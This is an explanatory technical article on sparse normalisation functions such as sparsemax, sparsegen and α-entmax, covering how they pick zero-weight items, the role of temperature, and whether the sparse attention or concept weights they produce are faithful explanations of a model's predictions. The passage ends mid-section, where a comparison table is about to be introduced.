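# Sparse normalisation functions and the faithfulness of sparse explanations

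## What is a sparse normalisation function, and what is a faithful explanation?

A sparse normalisation function turns a list of numbers into a list of non-negative weights that add up to a fixed total (usually 1), and some of the weights can be exactly zero. Engineers use these functions in neural networks where the network combines many items, such as the words of a sentence or a set of named visual features, and they want it to rely on only a few. The best-known example is sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016) proposed in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*.

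The items that keep some weight form a short list, which can be read as an explanation of the network's output. This reading is justified to the extent that the list is faithful, meaning that it matches what the prediction depended on.

### From scores to weights

Before normalisation, the network gives each item a score, written z. A score can be any number, positive or negative, so a list of scores does not yet say what share each item gets. The standard way to turn scores into shares is softmax:

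$$\text{softmax}_i(z) = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every entry positive, and dividing by the sum makes the entries add up to 1. The result is a point on the probability simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. With three items the simplex is a triangle. A corner gives all the weight to one item, a point along an edge splits it between two, and a point in the interior gives some weight to all three.

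Softmax always lands in the interior. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so an item with a terrible score still gets a sliver of weight. Martins and Astudillo describe this by saying that softmax has full support, where the support is the set of items with non-zero weight. Sparsemax instead returns the point of the simplex closest to the score vector, and that point often lies on an edge or at a corner. Here are both functions applied to some invented scores for the words of a short film review:

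| Word | Score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dull | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| plot | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| was | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| the | −1.0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Deciding which words counted under softmax requires a cut-off. Keeping the top two words covers 82% of the weight, while keeping every word with a weight above 0.1 includes "was". Neither rule corresponds to anything the network does. The problem gets worse as the number of items grows. Suppose one item out of 1,000 has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0. Softmax gives that item about 13% of the weight and every other item less than 0.1%. Almost any cut-off would then select only that item and leave out 87% of the weight.

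Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) measured how much such a tail can matter in *VLG-CBM*, which studies image classifiers that use a weighted sum of named concepts. On a dataset of bird photographs, they kept only the five largest concept weights for each species and set the rest to zero. This changed 49%, 81% and 98% of the predictions in three earlier models, which had been trained without a limit on the number of concepts per species. The weights belonged to a linear layer and had not passed through softmax, so the experiment concerns cut-offs in general. In their own model, trained to use about five concepts per species, only 0.12% of predictions changed. Such a small change was almost inevitable because there was little left to cut, but it does show the appeal of having the zeros in the model from the start.

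### Attention

Attention is a component that assigns a weight to each part of an input and outputs the weighted sum. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced it for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed size, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. The new network kept a separate vector, called an annotation, for each source word. For each word of the translation, it scored every annotation against its current internal state, converted the scores into weights with softmax, and used the weighted sum of the annotations to help choose the word.

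Bahdanau and colleagues' example of "the man", translated as "l'homme", shows why a weighted mixture is useful. French has several words for "the", and the right one depends on the noun that follows. When the network produced "l'", it put weight on both "the" and "man". They plotted such weights as a grid and read off which source positions mattered for each translated word.

The transformer, the design behind current large language models, uses the same idea in a more general form. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, defines the score as the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector, divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the "values".

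The survey *Attention in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes attention as assigning higher weights to more relevant elements. This description is natural, but it assumes that a vector with a high weight mostly carries information about the word at its position. The arithmetic guarantees only that the vector makes up a large share of the sum.

### Concept bottleneck models

The weighted items are pieces of the input in attention and human-readable concepts in a concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its present form. One part of the model, g, maps an input x to a score for each concept. A second part, f, predicts the label from those scores alone, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)).

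Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. For knee x-rays, the model scored ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then graded the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, it scored 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then chose among 200 species. The best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, and on the x-rays its error was slightly lower than the ordinary network's. The bottleneck lets a user edit a concept score and see how the prediction changes. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that score and get a new grade.

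Human experts supplied the concepts in both tasks. Many later designers ask a language model for a list of concepts instead. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extracted theirs from the internal features of an already trained image classifier, and used a language model only to name them and to label example images. Their list for the ImageNet collection of photographs had 2,648 concepts. The second part of the model is usually a single linear layer, in which a concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by its weight for that class. An explanation with thousands of entries is too long to read, so designers try to make most of the weights zero. Most do this with a penalty on the weights during training, and some use sparsemax.

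### Selection for each input and selection for each class

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) distinguishes static selection, which happens once during training and applies to the whole model, from dynamic selection, which the model repeats for every input. Attention is dynamic, so a word that gets zero weight in one sentence can get most of the weight in the next.

Concept bottleneck models mostly select a fixed set of concepts for each class. In the *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* of Du, Dou and colleagues (2025), for example, a small network reads a numerical encoding of each concept's text and produces a weight for that concept in each class. Sparsemax then sets many of these weights to zero. Neither step uses the image, so the concepts selected for a class are the same for every image. Du and colleagues call their selection dynamic, and it does change when the list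 of concepts is replaced, but not from one image to the next.

A class-level list gives the concepts that are allowed to count towards a class, but a particular image may use only some of them, because a selected concept with a score near zero contributes almost nothing. De Santis and colleagues give the example of pineapples, which ImageNet puts in one class whether they are peeled or growing in a field. Such a class may need many concepts, though any single picture needs only a few. They therefore prefer to count how many concepts make up a chosen share of the total contribution to each decision, 95% in their experiments. This count is closer to what someone asking about one picture wants to know, but it brings back a cut-off, since somebody has to choose the share.

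### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual source for the terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness". Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. An explanation can have either without the other, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes this explicit by defining a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

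Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented system that answers questions about a text and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, so they do better at their task. The highlights are useful and often plausible, but they are not faithful, because they have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

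Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness, because people who need an explanation don't know how the model works and can judge only whether the explanation sounds right.

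They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, so there is nearly always an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and set of inputs. This requires indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changes, and these tests rest on their own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, notes that different tests can lead to different conclusions and still calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

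### What sparsity promises

There are two main reasons to expect sparse weights to give better explanations. The first is that people can read a short list in full. Srivastava and colleagues chose five concepts per class as their main setting so that a user could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. The second is that an item with zero weight adds nothing to the weighted sum, so leaving it off the list doesn't misrepresent the sum, and nobody has to pick a cut-off.

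Treviso and Martins go further, arguing that faithfulness is naturally favoured when the component that selects the items is part of the model. That component then helps to make the decision it explains, unlike a separate program that inspects a finished model. The argument has some force, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting it untested. In their view, "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody still has to verify, and they give attention as an example of a component that was too easily assumed to be inherently interpretable.

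Much of the disagreement comes from running together three claims that a sparse explanation might support.

The **layer claim** is that unselected items have no effect at the layer where the selection happens. This is true of a weighted sum because an item with a weight of exactly zero adds nothing to it. When concepts are selected separately for each class, the claim applies only to that class's score. A concept with zero weight for "crow" cannot change the "crow" score, but it may have a large weight for "raven" and so still affect which of the two is chosen.

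**The input claim** is that the selected items are the inputs that drove the prediction. The translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues shows how this claim can fail while the layer claim holds. It builds its annotations with two recurrent networks, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards. In the phrase "the man", the backward network reads "man" first, so the annotation for "the" carries information about both words. If a sparse function gave "the" all the weight and "man" none, "man" could still determine the translation through the annotation for "the". Concept bottleneck models have the same problem one step earlier, because a selected concept's score does not reveal which parts of the image produced it.

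**The label claim is that the selected items mean what their labels say.** It matters mainly for concepts, since a word in a sentence needs no label. Koh and colleagues check it by measuring how often the model scores concepts correctly on images held back from training, but they acknowledge that a model can do well on this check by exploiting spurious correlations. This could happen with their bird data. To clean up noisy annotations, they gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A network could then score "black wings" correctly by recognising crows, whatever the wings look like in the photograph. The concept's score would carry information about species beyond its stated meaning, which researchers call leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021)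 traced concept scores back to the input and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

A skin-lesion image from De Santis and colleagues shows how much the claims can differ in a single case. Their model wrongly diagnosed the lesion as basal cell carcinoma, and the explanation prominently featured the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When they set that concept's score to zero, the diagnosis switched to the correct one, so the score did matter to the final layer. But they say the model had detected the nests in error, and the edit cannot show what in the image had raised the score.

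## How does sparsemax decide which items get zero weight?

Sparsemax gives zero weight to every item whose score is at or below a threshold, θ. Nobody chooses θ. It follows from the scores, because Martins and Astudillo define sparsemax as the point p of the probability simplex Δ that lies nearest to the score vector z:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \|p - z\|^2$$

Sparsemax minimises the squared Euclidean distance between the weights and the scores z, which is the sum of their squared differences. The weights that achieve this minimum are the Euclidean projection of z onto the simplex.

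With two items, the simplex is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and sparsemax returns the point on it nearest to the scores. If a perpendicular from the score point to the line containing this segment lands inside the segment, both items get some weight. If it lands beyond one end, the nearest point is that end, so one item gets all the weight and the other gets zero. For scores of t and 0, the first item's weight is (t + 1)/2 when t is between −1 and 1. The weight is 1 above that range and 0 below it. A lead of one point is therefore enough to give the other item zero weight, whereas softmax would still give it 27%.

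### Finding the threshold

With more items the nearest point still has a simple form. Call the difference between an item's score and its weight the item's gap. At the nearest point, all items with non-zero weight have the same gap. If two of them had different gaps, moving a little weight to the item with the larger gap would bring the weights closer to the scores. This shared gap is θ. An item with zero weight has a gap equal to its score, which cannot exceed θ, since otherwise moving some weight to that item would also help. Hence

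$$\text{sparsemax}_i(z) = \max(z_i - \theta,\ 0)$$

and θ is the only number for which these weights add up to 1. To find it, the algorithm does the following:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq \dots$
2. Find the largest k for which $1 + k z_{(k)} > \sum_{j \leq k} z_{(j)}$.
3. Compute $\theta = \left(\sum_{j \leq k} z_{(j)} - 1\right)/k$.
4. Subtract θ from every score and replace negative results with zero.

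The condition in step 2 is equivalent to the k-th score being greater than the θ that the top k items would produce on their own. When this holds, the k-th item gets a positive weight. Once the condition fails for some k, it fails for every larger k, because the left side minus the right side in step 2 never increases as k grows.

Here is the calculation for scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3:

| k | k-th score | Sum of top k | θ from top k | Is the score above θ? |
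| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | yes |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | yes |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 1.23 | no |
| 4 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.00 | no |

The third item narrowly misses getting a positive weight. Sharing the weight among the top three would give it 1.2 − 1.23 = −0.03, and weights on the simplex can't be negative. So k = 2, θ = 1.25, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the same scores weights of about 0.45, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.08.

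This procedure is older than sparsemax. *Projection onto the probability simplex* (2013) presents the same algorithm with a short proof, and notes that the pseudocode had already appeared elsewhere. The algorithm finds the support exactly rather than by iterative approximation, and sorting takes most of the running time. Martins and Astudillo's contribution was to use the projection inside neural networks and to work out the derivatives and loss function this requires.

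An item's weight also depends on the other items in the list. In the example, the item scoring 1.2 gets zero because of the item scoring 1.5. Without that item, θ would be 1.1, and the weights would be 0.9 for the top item and 0.1 for the item scoring 1.2. An item more than one point below the top score always gets zero, because the top item's weight cannot exceed 1 and so θ is at most one point below the top score. Whether an item closer to the top gets zero depends on how many other items there are and how high they score. A zero therefore means that an item scored too low relative to the others, though its own score may still be high.

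Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score raises the threshold θ by that number. Multiplying or dividing all the scores by the same number can change which items get zero weight, which is how temperature works.

Simpler ways to produce zeros include keeping the k highest scores and keeping every score above a fixed cut-off. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with sparsemax in terms of distance. If all query and key vectors in an attention layer have length 1 and the score is their dot product, a higher score means that the key is closer to the query. Sparsemax then selects exactly the keys within a distance of √(2 − 2θ), where θ is its score threshold, and the weights fall to zero at the edge of this region. With a fixed cut-off, the radius is also fixed, so there may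 be no keys inside it, and normalising the weights would then mean dividing zero by zero. Keeping the k nearest keys avoids this but always selects k, regardless of the scores. Sparsemax adjusts the radius until the weights add up to 1, so it always selects at least one key, and the number can vary between inputs.

### What happens to unselected items in training

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Doing this through a sparsemax layer requires the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output weight with respect to every input score.

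The derivation is short if a small change in the scores leaves the support S as it is. *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity* (2020) points out that this is almost always the case. Write |S| for the number of selected items. Since θ is the sum of the selected scores, minus 1, divided by |S|, raising one selected score by a small amount raises θ by 1/|S| of that amount. Raising an unselected score leaves θ where it was. Each selected weight is its score minus θ, so

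$$\frac{\partial\, \text{sparsemax}_i}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 1 - 1/|S| & \text{if } i = j \text{ and the item is selected} \\ -1/|S| & \text{if } i \neq j \text{ and both are selected} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, two items are selected, so the non-zero derivatives are ½ and −½. Raising the top score from 2.0 to 2.1 changes the weights to 0.80 and 0.20. Raising the third score from 1.2 to 1.24 changes no weights, because 1.24 is still below θ. Under softmax, the third item's weight would respond to any change in its score, at a rate of about 0.16 per point. The derivative of sparsemax is undefined only where an item is just entering or leaving the support, and a training program can use the value from either side at those points.

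*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) proves that derivatives are zero outside the support for a broad class of sparse attention functions, not just sparsemax.

An unselected item gets no training signal through this layer, even if including it would have improved the prediction. The gradient is zero for its score, and also for its vector, because the weighted sum multiplies that vector by zero. The item can regain weight only if other changes raise its score above θ or lower θ below its score.

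This happens easily in attention because the same parameters compute the scores of all words in all sentences, so an update prompted by the selected words also shifts the scores of the others.

The problem is worse for a mask that has one free score per feature and applies to the whole dataset. Each column of the Jacobian sums to zero, so under plain gradient descent the changes to the selected scores cancel out. Their sum and θ therefore stay the same unless an update pushes a selected item below θ. The remaining items then exceed the old θ by a total of more than 1, and θ rises to bring that total back to 1. Because θ never falls, a feature that drops out is never selected again.

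Dong and Arık (2023), in *SLM*, call this support collapse and observed it when training a mask on a dataset of 1,000 examples with 100 features each. With ordinary sparsemax, the number of selected features fell to well below 10 within 15 passes through the data. When they rescaled the scores at every step to select 30 features, the support consistently contained 30. They explain that the selected scores drift apart during training, so fewer items receive nonzero weight, and that rescaling controls this drift.

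Someone who reads the selected features as an explanation can misinterpret a zero. A feature may have a zero because it dropped out early in training, when the rest of the model was still poor, or because it is redundant. Dong and Arık used their rescaled method to select ten of 81 features for predicting house prices in Ames, Iowa. They were surprised that the ten included the number of full bathrooms but not the number of bedrooms above ground. They suggest that the bedroom count was left out because it correlates with the bathroom count. If so, the zero correctly shows that the model ignores the bedroom count, even though the count is informative about prices.

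Inside a network, items with zero weight receive no training signal through sparsemax. At the output, a suitable loss function solves this problem. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, is infinite when that probability is zero. Martins and Astudillo constructed a different loss, whose gradient with respect to the scores is the vector of sparsemax weights minus the vector of correct weights. Training therefore strongly raises the score of a correct label that has zero weight.

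In tasks where one item can have several labels, the sparsemax loss did consistently better than the softmax version on simulated documents once their average length passed about 400 words. On five real datasets, with two measures for each, sparsemax scored best in four of the ten comparisons, and its two alternatives in three each. A zero in these tasks means that the model has rejected a label, so the results are not direct evidence about explanations.

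### What a zero guarantees

Removing an unselected item from the list doesn't change the sparsemax weights of the other items. θ is set so that the amounts by which scores exceed it add up to 1. An unselected item adds nothing to this sum, so the same θ still works without it. In the example, deleting the item with a score of 1.2 leaves the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 unchanged. Under softmax, the same deletion raises the other three weights from about 0.45, 0.27 and 0.08 to 0.56, 0.34 and 0.10.

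Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that adding an item with a low enough score also leaves the existing weights unchanged under sparsemax and related functions, while under softmax it always lowers them. For sparsemax, "low enough" means at or below θ. The difference becomes large in long lists. If 1,000 more items with a score of 0.3 joined the example, the top item would keep its sparsemax weight of 0.75, but its softmax weight would fall from 0.45 to about 0.005. Under sparsemax, however, a new item with a score above θ takes weight from the others and can take all of it.

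Because the weights stay the same, so does the output of the attention layer. Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso (2026), in *EntmaxKV*, use this to make language models faster. A language model normally reads stored vectors for all earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to produce each new one. Duarte and colleagues prove that skipping tokens does not change the attention output if the tokens kept include the whole support. With softmax, skipping a token always removes some weight, and the output can change by up to 2Bδ, where δ is the total weight removed and B is the greatest length of any value vector. Keeping only the top two items of the example would give δ = 0.28 under softmax and δ = 0 under sparsemax.

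In practice, their program has to predict the support before processing all the tokens. They tested it on a model with α-entmax attention, a close relative of sparsemax. When the program kept a fixed 10% of 16,000 stored tokens, those tokens included 77% of the support on average and the output was off by about 9%, compared with 17% for a softmax model keeping the same share. A more flexible version kept about a third of the tokens, which included 99.88% of the support, and its output was off by 0.5%. The output is guaranteed to be exact only when the program keeps the whole support.

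A zero weight is limited evidence about the input because it depends on a single list of scores. The third item in the example is only 0.05 below θ, so a slightly different sentence could give it a positive weight. A transformer also has many attention layers, each with several "heads" that compute their own weights, so a word with zero weight in one head may have a large weight in another.

Deleting a word from the sentence and rerunning the network is different from deleting only its score from the list. An unselected word may have shaped its neighbours' vectors, as with "the man" in the translation network, so deleting the word could change the selected words' scores, the value of θ and the vectors that go into the weighted sum.

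### The first attention experiment

Martins and Astudillo tried sparsemax attention on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 pairs of English sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They replaced softmax with sparsemax in an existing design that used attention over the words of the premise. They also trained one version whose attention weights were independent of one another and another without attention.

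| System | Development accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attention | 81.84 | 80.99 |
| Independent weights | 82.11 | 80.84 |
| Softmax | 82.86 | 82.08 |
| Sparsemax | 82.52 | 82.20 |

Sparsemax scored 0.12 points higher than softmax on the test set and 0.34 points lower on the development set, which suggests that they performed equally well. This result was useful in 2016 because it showed that a network could ignore most of the words at the attention layer without losing accuracy.

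Martins and Astudillo also called the selection "more interpretable" and described the selected words as key to the decision. Their evidence was four examples picked from an earlier paper on the same task, all of which the system had classified correctly. In one, the premise describes a boy who rides on a camel while talking on his phone, and the hypothesis is that a boy is riding an animal. Sparsemax selected "rides", "on" and "camel". In another, a girl in a pink coat plays with a yellow toy golf club, and the hypothesis is that she is wearing a blue jacket. Sparsemax selected the relevant words, "a pink coat", but also "yellow", which describes the golf club.

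These selections are mostly plausible, but the experiment did not test whether they were faithful, and the network's design gives reasons to doubt that they were. As in the translation network, the word vectors came from a recurrent network, so the vector for "camel" could also carry information about the words before it. A second recurrent network read the hypothesis, starting from the final state of the first. Its final state helped to compute the score of every premise word and also fed directly into the part of the network that chose the label. An unselected word could therefore affect which words sparsemax selected, and could affect the label without passing through the attention layer.

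The version without attention, which used only the final states of the two encoders, still got 80.99% of the test pairs right. Most pairs evidently don't require selecting words. Martins and Astudillo did not measure how much their sparsemax system depended on the words it selected.

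## How does the temperature change which items are chosen?

A model divides every score by the temperature T, a positive number, before normalisation. Transformers use a fixed temperature for their attention scores, equal to the square root of the number of entries in each query or key vector. For vectors with 64 entries, T is 8. Under softmax, a lower temperature makes the weights more uneven, but all of them stay above zero. With the previous section's example scores (2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3), softmax still gives the second item 0.7% of the weight at T = 0.1. Under sparsemax, the temperature also determines how many items get any weight.

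### The entry rule

Sparsemax gives weight to the item ranked k if $1 + k z_{(k)} > \sum_{j \leq k} z_{(j)}$. Dividing every score by T and then multiplying both sides by T turns this condition into $T + k z_{(k)} > \sum_{j \leq k} z_{(j)}$. Moving $k z_{(k)}$ to the right-hand side gives

$$T > \sum_{j < k} \left(z_{(j)} - z_{(k)}\right)$$

Each term on the right is a shortfall, the amount by which the item's score falls below one of the higher scores. An item therefore gets weight exactly when T exceeds the sum of its shortfalls. This sum is the item's entry temperature.

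In the example, the second item is 0.5 below the first, so it is chosen when T is above 0.5. The third is 0.8 below the first and 0.3 below the second, so it is chosen when T is above the sum of these gaps, 1.1. The fourth is 1.7, 1.2 and 0.9 below the first three, so it is chosen when T is above 3.8.

The algorithm from the previous section confirms this at T = 2. The divided scores are 1.0, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.15. The top three add up to 2.35, so θ = (2.35 − 1)/3 = 0.45, and the weights are 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 and 0. The same calculation at other temperatures gives:

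| T | Score 2.0 | Score 1.5 | Score 1.2 | Score 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

When k items have nonzero weight, each one's weight is 1/k plus (its score minus the average of the k scores)/T. Raising T shrinks the second term and moves the weights towards equal shares.

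Martins and Astudillo point out that sparsemax puts all the weight on the top item when the temperature is low enough but still above zero, whereas softmax only approaches this as T goes to zero. Sparsemax does this once T is no larger than the top item's lead over the second. If several items tie for the top score, they share all the weight as long as T is no larger than their lead over the next item multiplied by the number of tied items.

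Each further item usually requires a larger rise in temperature than the one before. The entry temperature of the item ranked k + 1 is higher than that of the item ranked k by k times the difference between their scores, because that difference counts once for each of the k higher-scoring items. If the scores in a long list are evenly spaced 0.1 apart, sparsemax selects 4 items at T = 1, 9 at T = 4 and 18 at T = 16, so doubling the number of selected items requires roughly four times the temperature.

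### Nested supports

Temperature sets how many items sparsemax selects but doesn't change their order. Entry temperatures never decrease down the ranking, so whenever sparsemax selects an item, it also selects every item with a higher score. For fixed scores, the supports are therefore nested, meaning that every item selected at a low temperature is still selected at a higher one.

In the film review from the first section, the words were "dull", "plot", "was" and "the", from highest score to lowest. Raising T adds "plot", then "was", then "the", so no temperature gives a list that includes "the" but leaves out "was". If a model scores an important word too low, a higher temperature can add that word to the explanation only along with every word ranked above it.

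Items with equal scores enter together, so some list lengths may be impossible. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 1 can give a list of one item or three, but not two. Without ties, a suitable temperature can produce any length. Rescaling a mask to keep exactly 30 features, as Dong and Arık did, amounts to choosing a temperature above the 30th feature's entry temperature and no higher than the 31st's.

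An item's entry temperature also shows how close it was to being selected, which a zero weight does not. At T = 1, the third and fourth items in the example both have zero weight, but their entry temperatures show that only the third was a near miss. A new item enters with a weight close to zero, so the weights change gradually even though the list of selected items changes abruptly.

Changing T in a trained model changes the weights and therefore the output, so the support at T = 2 does not explain a prediction made at T = 1. Also, the supports are guaranteed to be nested only if the scores stay fixed. In a transformer, each attention layer's output helps determine the scores in the next, so if an engineer changes the temperature in every layer, the guarantee holds only in the first. The guarantee is more useful for a concept bottleneck model like that of Du and colleagues, in which a network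 computes the scores from the text of the concepts. Changing T after training does not change those scores, so it only lengthens or shortens each class's list.

### Sparsegen

Temperature sometimes appears under another name. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, wanted an explicit control over sparsity, which sparsemax in its original form lacks. Their function, sparsegen, adds a term to the distance that sparsemax minimises. In its linear form it is

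$$\text{sparsegen-lin}(z) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \|p - z\|^2 - \lambda \|p\|^2, \qquad \lambda < 1$$

The squared length of p is 1 at a corner of the simplex, where one item has all the weight, and smallest when all the weights are equal. A positive λ rewards length, so it pushes the solution towards the corners.

When the expression is expanded, the terms that contain p are $(1-\lambda)\|p\|^2 - 2\,p \cdot z$, which equal $(1-\lambda)\left\|p - \frac{z}{1-\lambda}\right\|^2$ apart from a constant. Since 1 − λ is positive, minimising them means finding the point of the simplex nearest to z/(1 − λ). Sparsegen-lin is therefore sparsemax at temperature T = 1 − λ, and a larger λ means fewer items.

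In the four-score example, λ = 0 is ordinary sparsemax and selects two items, λ = 0.5 selects only the top item, and λ = −1 selects three. One sentence in the paper reverses the limits, with equal weights as λ approaches 1, but the formula and the experiments both show that a larger λ gives sparser weights.

Laha and colleagues tested sparsegen-lin as the attention mechanism in translation and summarisation models, choosing λ by accuracy on validation data. From French to English, it scored 37.27 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Sparsemax scored 36.73 and softmax 36.38. From English to French, sparsegen-lin and sparsemax both scored 35.78, slightly below softmax at 36.00. The test sets had only about 1,000 sentence pairs, so differences this small are weak evidence that tuning the temperature improves translation, but they do suggest that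 tuning it doesn't lower accuracy much.

Laha and colleagues also describe the attention patterns at larger λ as more interpretable, because fewer source words had weight for each translated word. This is simply the effect of a lower temperature, and it makes the explanation shorter but not necessarily more faithful. Lower temperatures can also make the weights more sensitive to changes in the scores. The same change can move the weights up to 1/(1 − λ) times as far as under ordinary sparsemax, or up to four times as far at λ = 0.75, the value in their published examples.

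A second function in the same paper, sparsehourglass, sets the temperature from the scores by a formula. Its motivation is that sparsemax treats scores of 0 and 1 exactly like scores of 100 and 101, giving the second item all the weight in both cases. Laha and colleagues think the second pair should get something closer to an even split, because the relative difference is tiny. For K items, sparsehourglass is sparsemax at

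$$T = \frac{\left|\sum_i z_i\right| + Kq}{1 + Kq}$$

where q is a constant that the designer chooses. With q = 1, the scores 0 and 1 give T = 1 and the same result as before, while 100 and 101 give T of about 68 and weights of 0.493 and 0.507. The ranking is unaffected, but adding the same number to every score can now change how many items get weight. A very large q makes T approach 1 and brings back sparsemax.

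### α-entmax

The other common way to control sparsity is to replace sparsemax with a different member of a larger family. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* built this family, α-entmax, on the observation that softmax and sparsemax both solve the same kind of problem:

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z) = \arg\max_{p \in \Delta}\ p \cdot z + H_\alpha(p), \qquad H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha - 1)} \sum_j \left(p_j - p_j^\alpha\right)$$

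The first term is larger when more weight is on high scores, and the second, the Tsallis entropy, is larger when the weight is more spread out. As α approaches 1, $H_\alpha$ becomes the Shannon entropy and the solution becomes softmax. At α = 2, the solution is sparsemax.

The entropy also determines whether an item can get zero weight. Under Shannon entropy, increasing an item's weight from zero raises the entropy at an infinite rate, so every item gets some weight. For any α above 1, this rate is finite, so a low enough score outweighs the gain in entropy and the item gets zero weight.

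The solution again has a threshold. Written with a temperature, it is

$$\alpha\text{-entmax}_i(z/T) = \Big[\max\big((\alpha - 1)(z_i/T - \theta),\ 0\big)\Big]^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

where θ is the only number for which the weights add up to 1. Setting α = 2 gives the sparsemax formula. For α = 1.5, the exponent is 2, and finding θ means solving a quadratic equation, which a program can do exactly after sorting the scores. For most other values, it searches for θ numerically. This works because raising θ always lowers the total weight, so the program can tell from any trial value whether to go up or down.

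The entry rule follows from the same fact. Suppose θ were exactly level with the score of the item ranked k. If the items above it then had a total weight of less than 1, θ would have to come down, and the item would get some weight. If they already had a total of 1 or more, it would get none. The item therefore enters exactly when

$$\sum_{j<k} \left[\frac{(\alpha-1)\left(z_{(j)} - z_{(k)}\right)}{T}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)} < 1$$

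For sparsemax, this is the earlier rule. For α = 1.5, it amounts to squaring the shortfalls, adding them up, taking the square root and halving the result. The third item in the example, with shortfalls of 0.8 and 0.3, enters above ½√(0.64 + 0.09) ≈ 0.43. The entry temperatures for three members of the family are:

| α | Second item | Third item | Fourth item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
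| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.13 |
| 2 (sparsemax) | 0.50 | 1.10 | 3.80 |

At T = 1, setting α = 1.5 selects three items, with weights of about 0.593, 0.270 and 0.137, while sparsemax selects two. As α approaches 1, the temperatures at which items start to receive weight all fall towards zero, which is why softmax gives weight to every item.

The rule for the second item also determines when a single item gets all the weight. At T = 1, this happens when its score exceeds the next highest score by at least 1/(α − 1). This gap is 1 for sparsemax, 2 for α = 1.5, 4 for α = 1.25 and infinite for softmax.

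*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) tested one transformer with α fixed at 1.5 in every attention head and another that learned a separate α for each head. Replacing softmax did not reduce quality on four translation tasks, and the fixed version trained at 90% of softmax's speed.

### How changing α differs from changing T

For fixed scores, α and T both affect how many items are chosen, but neither can change the order of the items. Raising α raises the temperature at which each item below the top score enters the support, so at a given T the support for a larger α lies inside the support for a smaller one.

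In the maximisation problem, dividing the scores by T has the same effect as multiplying the entropy by T, so temperature sets how strongly the function favours spreading the weight. Changing α, by contrast, changes the shape of the entropy, which affects how the function treats crowded lists, how much weight it gives to items that barely qualify, and how the weights respond during training.

To see the effect of crowding, compare sparsemax at T = 2 with α = 1.5 at T = 1. With two items they agree on the support, since both give the lower item zero weight once it is 2 points behind. Now suppose several items tie for the top score. The table shows how far below them another item can be before it gets zero weight:

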